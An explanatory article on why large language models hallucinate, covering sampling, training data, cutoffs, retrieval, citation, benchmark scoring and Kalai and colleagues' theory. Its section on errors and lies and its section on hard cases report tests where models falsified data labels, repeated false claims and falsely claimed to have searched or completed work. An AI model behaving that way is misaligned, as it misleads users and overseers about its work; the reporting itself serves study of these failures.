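# Hallucination and stochastic parroting in large language models: why fluent, cited answers can still be unfounded

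## How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. They write fluently on almost any subject, but they occasionally state an invented fact in the same assured prose, an error that researchers call hallucination. Sometimes they also cite a reference that does not exist or does not support the claim. Some critics think these errors reflect the nature of the technology itself. In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches word forms together by probability, without reference to meaning. Judging either the errors or this description requires some knowledge of how a model produces an answer.

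### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page for one of the company's models, puts a million tokens at roughly 555,000 words, so an average word takes nearly two tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete.

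Suppose that a user asks for the birthday of Ilse Brandvoort, an invented bridge engineer whom a handful of web pages mention. The table gives made-up probabilities for what the model might answer. For comparison, it does the same for Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about whom people have written a great deal. (A real model would write the day and the month as separate tokens; the table treats each date as one step.)

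| Answer | Ilse Brandvoort | Claude Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 12 March | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 30 April | 0.3% | 96.0% |
| 4 July | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 19 September | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| The other 361 dates together | 96.0% | 3.0% |
| "I don't know" | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Suppose the random draw for Brandvoort gives 12 March. The model then writes "Her birthday is 12 March", although her real birthday, in this example, is 19 September. The draw had a 0.3% chance of giving the right date and a 98.7% chance of giving a wrong one. A second attempt would most likely produce a different date. Software can instead always choose the most likely entry, but here that would give 1 January every time, which is also wrong. The reader sees none of these probabilities, and the sentence about Brandvoort looks as certain as "His birthday is 30 April" does for Shannon.

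Real models behave this way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues think it is a mistake to blame the word-by-word procedure itself, because anyone can rewrite a probability distribution over whole texts as a series of next-word probabilities, and human speakers also produce one word at a time. The trouble in Brandvoort's column is that training produced nearly equal probabilities.

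### What training puts into the model

In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives passages from a very large body of text and predicts each next token. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the token that actually follows more probable. A model often has hundreds of billions of weights. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law about one of the company's strongest models, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, including web pages, reference works, technical documentation, source code and text generated by other models.

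After training, only the weights remain. A model can use them to reproduce some passages word for word and to state many facts in new wording. The weights make "Florence" a likely continuation of a question about Dante's birthplace, but they don't record which documents made it likely. To find where a wrong statement came from, researchers have to search the training text. *HALoGEN* (2025) did this for a large set of invented facts and sorted them by what the text contained. In some cases, the text contained the correct fact. In others, it contained a wrong fact, or a true one that is misleading out of context. In the rest, it contained none of these, and the model had generalised too far.

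A language model learns fluency and facts through the same process, but it sees far more examples of fluency. Every sentence in the training text is an example of spelling, grammar and tone, while the date of Brandvoort's birth may occur in one sentence out of trillions of tokens, or in none. The model can't work out the date from other examples either. Kalai and colleagues point out that birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern a learner can pick up, and that each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), shows theoretically that pretraining leads to a certain rate of invention on arbitrary facts that tend to appear only once. It finds no statistical reason for invention on facts that recur, or on systematic ones such as arithmetic.

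*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports that models answer trivia questions more accurately when more training documents mention both the subject of the question and its answer, for instance both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned the pair, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. The questions with few documents don't seem to be harder in themselves, since human annotators who had a background text to read did best on them. The researchers also retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, and its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many. The document counts are rough, since only about 60% of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained anything useful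 for answering the question. The percentages are specific to the models of 2022, but the dependence on repetition is a more durable finding, and the retraining makes it hard to attribute to other causes.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions. It may follow a question with three more, as a quiz sheet would. Users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had to supply worked examples and a format to get an answer. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a later shift from showing the model a pattern to telling an assistant what one wants. This shift came from post-training, in which developers train the model further on example conversations, human judgements of which reply is better, and tasks that a program can score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the aim of this stage as an assistant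 that behaves in line with the values in the company's published constitution.

Post-training can teach facts too, but it mainly changes which of the possible continuations the model produces: their format and tone, the use of tools, and abstention (declining to answer). In the table above, it can move probability from the 366 dates to the last row, though the amount varies. Anthropic reports that when Mythos 5.1 answers factual questions from memory, it abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Many common tests give points for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know", which is one reason models keep guessing.

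### The training cutoff

The training cutoff is the date after which events are absent from a model's training text. OpenAI's specification page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 30 April 2026 as that model's cutoff. The model reached the European market on 3 September, when its training text was already four months out of date. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for the company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

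The stated cutoff date is only approximate. OpenAI says its web crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended in about May 2026 and that it last collected any training data on 6 August, both later than the stated cutoff. Anthropic defines its published cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and lists the end of the training data separately, though for Fable 5.1 both fall in June 2026. Models probably also have less knowledge of events shortly before the cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years, so the training text contains few documents about something that happened only a few weeks before the cutoff, and models learn facts badly when few documents mention them.

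Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns users that a model "may not have accurate information" about events after its training cutoff. However, the sampling procedure does not prevent the model from answering questions about those events. If a user asks who holds an office today, a model without access to newer text can still produce a name, most likely that of the person who held the office when its training text ended.

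### Memory and retrieved text

A model can also draw its answer from retrieved documents. Retrieval means fetching documents, for example by web search, and adding them to the model's input before it answers. It does not change the model's weights. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) prints a complete input of this kind for a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The input starts with the model's training cutoff, December 2023, and the current date, 26 July 2024. It then gives instructions on when to cite, a one-sentence document naming Kampala as the capital of Uganda, and the question of what the capital of Uganda is. The model receives all of this, including the date, as a single sequence of tokens.

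The example also shows how hard it is to tell from the output which of the two places a word came from. The model's next word, "Kampala", could have come from the document or from what the model learned in training, since training text often mentions that Kampala is Uganda's capital.

If the model were given a page stating Ilse Brandvoort's date of birth, nearly all of the probability in her column would move to 19 September. Kandpal and colleagues found this effect with trivia questions. When a search turned up a relevant document, the model depended much less on having seen the fact many times in training.

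### A search-backed answer, step by step

Commercial assistants carry out retrieval in a sequence that their developers document fairly openly.

1. The model's first output is either an answer or a request to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation of Claude's search function, Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information or on something outside its training data, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge. Application developers can shift this balance through their instructions. If no search takes place, the whole answer comes from the weights and from whatever the user typed.

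2. The model writes the query. This is seldom the user's own question. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the case of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might turn this into "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". A single fact typically takes Claude one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more.

3. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and something has to choose among them. In the basic version of Claude's tool, every result goes into the text that the model reads. In newer versions the model first writes and runs a small program that filters the results, and only what passes the filter reaches it.

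4. The model reads what is left, often excerpts and not whole pages. It may then search again with a narrower query. In OpenAI's example the second query is for one particular drug, CHS-114, which the user had never mentioned.

5. The model composes the answer token by token, exactly as before. The retrieved text now weighs on the probabilities, and so do the weights. No switch turns memory off.

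6. Citations go in. In Claude's case each one carries the address and title of a page and up to 150 characters of its text. The citation mark can itself be a predicted token: van Dort and Heuss studied the point at which their model either opens a bracket for a reference or ends the sentence with a full stop. A model can therefore recall an answer from training and then attach a document that happens to confirm it.

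Errors can enter at each of these steps, and OpenAI tells users that search results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect".

Search is one of several tools. GPT-6 Astra can also search a user's files, run code and operate a computer, and all of Anthropic's current models can use tools. The result of a calculation or a file search comes back as text for the model to read, just as retrieved pages do. Afridi and colleagues observe that "the model" and "the deployed system" have become hard to separate. Both correct facts and errors in an assistant's answer may come from the weights, a search engine or a few lines of code.

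Anthropic's documentation prints a sample response to a question about when Claude Shannon was born. The response says he was born on 30 April 1916 in Petoskey, Michigan, and its only citation is to Shannon's Wikipedia article. The excerpt in the citation ends after his dates of birth and death and a list of professions, without mentioning Petoskey. The birthplace is correct, but a reader cannot tell from the response whether the model read it further down the page or produced it from memory. The same question about what a claim is based on applies to every sentence a model writes, including true ones that cite a real source.

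## What counts as a hallucination, and how it is measured

A workable definition of a hallucination is a specific statement that a model presents as fact although neither its training nor the preceding text supports it. By this definition, a birthday that a model makes up for Ilse Brandvoort is a hallucination, but Anthropic's sample answer about Claude Shannon is not, because either a web page or the training text supported it.

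The word "specific" leaves out vague remarks, such as that an engineer "made important contributions to the field", which can hardly be wrong. "Presents as fact" leaves out open guesses, such as "I don't know, but it may have been in March", which warn the reader not to rely on the month. The clause about support is the hardest to apply, because it concerns where a statement came from rather than whether it is true. Applying it strictly requires searching the training text, as the HALoGEN researchers did, and few people can do that for a commercial model unless they work at the company that built it.

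### Two uses of the word

Researchers mostly use "hallucination" in one of two ways, and neither matches this definition exactly. Many, including Kalai and colleagues, mean a plausible but false statement. Others mean a statement that departs from a document the user supplied. The second use comes from earlier research on automatic summaries, where a true statement could count as a hallucination if the original article did not contain it.

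Suppose a user asks for a summary of an old newspaper article that says one of Brandvoort's bridges opened in 1962, when it actually opened in 1964. A summary that gives 1962 matches the article but is false. A summary that gives 1964 is true but departs from the article, perhaps because the model learned the right year in training. A summary that gives 1971 is false and also departs from the article.

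Which meaning of "hallucination" is appropriate depends on the task. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract needs to know what it says, including its mistakes, while someone who asks when a bridge opened needs the right year. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a results page from a firm that benchmarks AI models, describes tests of both sorts. In a test of legal work, graders check every document a model drafts against the task's source files. A draft with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. In AA-Omniscience itself, a grader compares short answers to factual questions with an answer key.

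### Errors, lies and confabulation

Some false statements have support in the training text, which contained the wrong fact in some of the cases that HALoGEN traced. A model that repeats a mistake from a hundred web pages has made an ordinary error, as has a model that slips in a long multiplication. A reader can't tell a date copied from a bad source from an invented one, but the remedies differ. Better training text would correct the copied date, though it would do little to help a model get Brandvoort's birthday right if hardly anyone has written about her.

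A liar says something they believe to be false in order to deceive. The model that gives 12 March as Brandvoort's birthday isn't hiding a better answer, because it gave the correct date a probability of only 0.3%. Models do sometimes behave in ways that are closer to lying than to hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, includes tests by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or held back a correction.

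The term "hallucination" has stuck mainly through habit, and some researchers prefer "confabulation". Neurologists use that word when patients with damaged memories fill the gaps with invented events and sincerely believe them. It fits the Brandvoort case better, because a hallucination is ordinarily a false perception and the model is not perceiving anything. However, "confabulation" also suggests sincere belief, and it is unclear whether a model has beliefs.

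### "ChatGPT is bullshit"

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, want to drop both words. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), they borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who keeps track of the truth to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it has the desired effect.

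The three philosophers argue that the purpose of a language model is to produce text that resembles human writing, and that truth is not part of this purpose. They call speech that is indifferent to truth "soft" bullshit, and call it "hard" bullshit if the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what they are doing. They think ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and that whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether such a system can have intentions. They worry that the usual terms mislead the public and policymakers. "Hallucination" suggests that the machine tries to report what it perceives and sometimes misperceives. "Confabulation" suggests that something unusual happens when the output is false, although the model produces true statements by the same process.

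Those who want to replace "hallucination" with "bullshit" are right that a model produces correct and invented answers by the same sampling procedure. "Bullshit" therefore describes the correct birthday for Shannon just as well as the invented one for Brandvoort. It can't replace "hallucination" because it doesn't help anyone decide which of the two birthdays to doubt.

The claim of indifference is also more convincing for a model that has only been pretrained than for a finished assistant. Pretraining makes the next token more probable whether or not the sentence is true. In post-training, developers can reward a model for answers that a checker marks as correct and for admitting that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives some evidence that the results differ between models. On the hard questions of AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.6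 Sol gave a wrong answer in 92% of the cases where it failed to give the right one, although the instructions told it to say when it didn't know, which looks a good deal like indifference. For GPT-6 Astra the figure was 51%, and its share of right answers was four points higher than Sol's. If Astra had refused questions at random, it would have lost right answers along with wrong ones. Its refusals therefore seem to fall mostly on questions it would have got wrong, though Astra may also know more than Sol, which would hide some of the loss.

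A defender of the "bullshit" label can reply that post-training rewards whatever the checker accepts, and that a model that withholds an answer to improve its score still doesn't care about truth. This may be right, but if caring about truth means having a certain attitude, counting right and wrong answers can't show whether a model has it. If it means only a tendency to withhold false answers, then models can be more or less indifferent to truth, and Astra is less indifferent than Sol.

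### Hard cases

With the probabilities in the Brandvoort example, about one attempt in 330 gives her real birthday, 19 September, by luck. The statement is true, but it is still a hallucination because the model has nothing to base it on. If hallucination meant falsehood, this attempt would be fine and the others would not, though the model did the same thing each time. A test with an answer key counts the lucky guess as knowledge. Such guesses raise the score very little when questions have hundreds of possible answers, but they can raise it a great deal when there are only two.

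**An accurate summary of a false document.** If a company's report claims that sales rose by 8% when they fell, a summary that repeats the claim is not a hallucination, because the report supports it. But the summary is true only if it attributes the claim, as in "The report says that sales rose by 8%." Without the attribution, the statement is false and readers can't tell that the error came from the report.

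Invented details are not hallucinations when a user asks for fiction. A user who requests the life story of an imaginary engineer wants made-up dates, and the model doesn't present them as fact. If the same user later asks whether the engineer really existed and the model says yes, that answer is a hallucination. People can also copy invented material out of the conversation that explained it was invented. If someone pastes a made-up court case from a training exercise into a legal brief, that person has made the error.

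A user asks a model to analyze a sales chart, but the upload fails, and the model describes steady growth with a dip in the third quarter. Nothing in the input supports this description. The answer also implies that the model has seen the chart, which would be false even if the description happened to match it.

In a similar test, OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally require a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final message fails to mention this. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. In a related test on coding tasks, OpenAI counted false reports about completed actions, access to tools, checks and work still running in the background. Sol's rate was four times Astra's. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke such reports. It also ran both tests without the instructions its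 products include to prevent the problem, so ChatGPT users should encounter it less often.

OpenAI lists these results under deception, not hallucination. The better label depends on the model's input. If the input contains an error message from the search tool, a claim to have searched contradicts that message, and "deception" seems reasonable. If an upload fails without leaving a message, the model has no information about the failure to conceal, and the invented chart is much more like the invented birthday.

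### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience is useful here because it records refusals separately from wrong answers. The first version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, ranging from law, health and business to software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then revised or dropped the unclear ones. One draft question was "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?", which makes sense only to someone with the source page open. The agent rewrote it to ask which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop. The researchers also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard.

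Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. They are instructed to give only the answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts each response into one of four classes. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

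The grader treats a hedged guess as a refusal. One sample response says that the model doesn't know who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, yet the response counts as not attempted. This fits the definition of hallucination, since the model doesn't present either name as fact. Other grading rules fit it less well. Under the grader's instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when the right answer is software version "1.5.0", but 1.75 metres is acceptable for a man who is 1.73 metres tall. Some of the "hallucinations" in the results are therefore answers most readers would call imprecise.

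From these classes, Artificial Analysis calculates three figures:

- Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong, partially correct and unattempted ones.
- The index is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. It runs from −100 to 100, and refusals neither raise nor lower it. The current version calls it the Net Score.

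Most tests report only accuracy, which rewards guessing. The index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the score on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

### From the rate to the number of false answers

The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right, so it is not the share of the model's answers that are false, though people often read it that way. To find that share, one has to combine the rate with the accuracy.

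For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The hallucination rate covers only the 32.8% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so wrong answers made up 0.726 × 32.8%, or 23.8%, of all responses. The index is accuracy minus this share of wrong answers, 67.2 − 23.8, or about 43. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions and refused the other 6.6%. The remaining 2.4% of its responses were partially correct.

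The table repeats this calculation for other models on the first version of the test. Its "wrong when it answered" column leaves out refusals and partially correct answers. The accuracy figures and hallucination rates for the three older models come from Jackson and colleagues and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong when it answered | Index |
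|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% | 25% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% | 43 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index when the test came out in November 2025. Its hallucination rate is far lower than Fable 5.1's, but it gave more false answers. Fable 5.1 is more likely to guess when it doesn't have the answer, but it answers correctly almost twice as often.

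Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, gave wrong answers to the same share of questions as Fable 5. But when Haiku did answer, it was wrong more than half the time, while Fable 5 was right about three times in four. Comparing the two on false answers alone would miss this difference. The "wrong when it answered" column matters most to someone reading an answer, and it isn't among the three figures that Artificial Analysis calculates.

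A model can also get a very low hallucination rate by rarely answering. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%. Judging by its name, the model has about a billion weights, too few to hold many of these facts, so it must have refused nearly every question. Jackson and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in the index. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They thought the problem was mostly theoretical, because all 36 attempted at least 42% of the questions.

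The index also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1's shares of right and wrong answers were both 1.8 percentage points higher than Fable 5's, so the two models tie. Anthropic reported the same trade-off between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might take away only half a point for a wrong answer, in which case Fable 5.1 would lead by about 55 to 54. If a wrong answer lost three points, which might suit questions about drug doses, Fable 5 would score about −1 and Fable 5.1 about −4, and both would do worse than a model that refused every question.

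Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra an index of 44 at its "high" setting, one point above Fable 5.1, and Astra made fewer guesses. The third-best accuracy on the page was Fable 5's 65%, so Astra's accuracy was no higher than that, and at most about 22% of its responses were wrong. Astra probably answered slightly fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 and made slightly fewer false statements.

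### The current version

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so scores from the two versions don't belong in the same ranking. Artificial Analysis now ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a Net Score of 67. Its wrong answers therefore make up about 12% of the total (79 − 67). It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12 divided by 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be about six points higher or lower. The new version is harder, so the change of questions can't easily explain the improvement over Fable 5.1.

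The lowest hallucination rate on the new version is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting. Here a low rate does mean few false answers. Even if Carbon had got nothing right, only 4% of its responses would have been wrong, against 12% for Fable 5.2. But Carbon must also have given fewer right answers than Fable 5.2. Its Net Score is not among the top three, the lowest of which is 64, so its accuracy can't be much above 66%. Someone who can look up whatever the model refuses to answer may well prefer Carbon, while Fable 5.2 is more useful to someone who has no other source and can live with some errors.

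Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the questions and keeps the rest private so that developers can't train their models on the whole test. Across 86 models, the average Net Score was only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Training on the public questions should have made scores on them clearly higher.

The results also apply more narrowly than a headline such as "12% wrong" suggests. The researchers chose difficult questions, and the average user asks easier ones. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British. GPT-5 wrote the questions, which could favour OpenAI's models if the phrasing suits them. An overall figure also doesn't show the large differences between subjects. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's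 company xAI, in health and the sciences. The models have no search tool and give only short answers, so the test can't measure how often an assistant misreads a web page or cites a source that doesn't support its claim. A test called HalluHard examines those errors.

Artificial Analysis's results for Fable 5.2 apply to particular reasoning settings and to a service that can fall back on another model, so the model's name alone doesn't identify what was tested. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic's servers passed requests that raised safety flags to one of two Opus models, which wrote about 4% of the text in Artificial Analysis's wider set of tests.

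### OpenAI's own figures

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, Artificial Analysis put Astra's hallucination rate at 51%. Both figures can be right, because they almost certainly measure different things.

OpenAI's launch post also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate statements about its own capabilities. Since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is 2.9, this is probably the test that produced those two figures. In that case, the 4.2% covers false claims such as "I have saved the file" from a model that can't save files, and doesn't measure how often Astra invents birthdays or court cases.

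The figure also changed on the day of the launch. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a report for *Fortune*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in one from 5:20 p.m., by which time most readers could probably open the page. Sol's rate fell from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same revision. By the following evening, both figures had returned to their original values. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made corrections to give its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run.

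Variation of that size is about as large as Astra's entire score, so the difference between 2% and 4.2% may mean very little. Astra's advantage over Sol is more reliable, at 8 points with one pair of figures and 7.4 with the other. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, complained that OpenAI's system card gives hardly any details of the test, not even the number of items. Readers need that number to estimate how much of the variation could be chance. A score of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way with 500 items, and about 0.6 points with 5,000.

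To measure errors about the world, OpenAI uses conversations in which ChatGPT users flagged a factual mistake by an earlier model. It gives the same conversations to a new model and checks whether the reply contains any factual error, and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than Sol, especially when the models have little time to reason. If Sol made some of the flagged mistakes, the comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because almost any other model will look better on a collection of one model's known mistakes. OpenAI also warns that error rates in this test are much higher than in ordinary use, since it picked the conversations for their mistakes. AA-Omniscience has a similar bias towards hard questions, so neither test shows how often an everyday answer from ChatGPT or Claude contains an invented fact.

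## Why training leads models to guess

Results such as those on AA-Omniscience show how often models guess, but not why. The most widely discussed explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint that researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech released in September 2025. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* the following April.

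After pretraining, a model guesses fluently about facts that its training text rarely mentions. Post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but developers compare their models on tests where guessing earns a higher score.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and none of the chatbots searched the web.

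| Chatbot | Title given | University and year given |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT, 2007 |
| Correct answer | Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |

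Every title would suit a dissertation in Kalai's field. The models had learned what such titles look like, and ChatGPT also gave the right university, but none of them gave the correct title. Newer models made the same kind of error when the researchers asked them in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

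### From generating to classifying

The argument about pretraining connects the task of producing valid text to the task of deciding whether a given text is valid. The second task is a classification problem, like sorting photographs into dogs and cats, and statisticians have studied for decades why classifiers fail. Kalai and colleagues show that any language model can be used as a classifier, and that its error rate as a classifier sets a minimum for its error rate as a generator.

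They start with a finite set of plausible texts, such as every sentence that gives someone a birthday. Some of the texts are valid and the rest are errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. The classification test, which they call Is-It-Valid, is half valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training text, and half errors, drawn at random with equal chances. The model "accepts" a text if it gives the text a probability greater than one divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem is then:

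G ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ

- G is the generation error rate, the probability that a text produced by the model is an error.
- M is the misclassification rate, the share of texts in the Is-It-Valid test that the model wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors. When the model answers questions, the fraction becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones.
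- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces texts that it would accept and how often those same texts occur in the source.

Suppose a model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365, for a group of people whose birthdays are not in its training data. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It therefore classifies all the errors correctly but all the true birthdays incorrectly, which makes M one half. Each question has two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. No text exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives G ≥ 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

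For a famous person, the model might put 96% on the correct date and spread the remaining 4% evenly over the other dates. It then accepts the true date and rejects all the wrong ones, so M is zero and the theorem sets no minimum.

The proof treats wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected texts separately. An error that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E| but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to G as to M. Wrongly rejected texts are valid texts with a low probability, at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model produces low-probability texts, taken together, about as often as they occur in the source. Valid texts can account for only a little of this output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

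The theorem holds for any kind of network. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real training text has plenty, which should make hallucination worse. The version of the theorem that covers questions also assumes that people ask about each subject as often as the training text covers it, which Kalai and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

The most important condition is that δ, which measures miscalibration, is small. Some models, such as one that always answers "I don't know", make no errors but are badly calibrated. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model produced the texts above the threshold too rarely, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training makes such improvements. Published measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often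 it was right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues call facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, "arbitrary facts." They derive a minimum error rate for these facts from the training text alone. This minimum depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

If six of ten birthday statements are about Claude Shannon, two are about another person, and the other two are about two people mentioned once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. Alan Turing found that this share also estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. A source that has produced many names only once probably has many more to come.

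A model that answers questions drawn from that source will therefore be asked about an unfamiliar person about 20% of the time. Its guess will nearly always be wrong, and if it is calibrated, it says "I don't know" only about as often as that phrase appears in its training text. The singletons indicate how many facts are missing from the training text. They are not necessarily the facts the model gets wrong, since it may have memorised some of them.

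The full theorem subtracts some corrections:

G ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The result holds with at least 99% probability. Suppose a model trains on 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 20%, the second term is 0.5 percentage points and the third is 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model gives a false birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example. If the model trains on only a million statements with the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the minimum falls below 8%.

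These are minimum rates, and real models can do much worse. BLOOM got most trivia questions wrong even for facts that were not singletons, where about ten training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. Kalai and colleagues note that book and article references usually appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing them. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

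### Errors that more data would not fix

Some errors come from a model that is unsuited to the task. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Given the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of" to predict the next word. The probability of "her mind" is therefore the same after both prompts, as is the probability of "his mind", so the model is wrong at least half the time across the two prompts, however much text it trains on.

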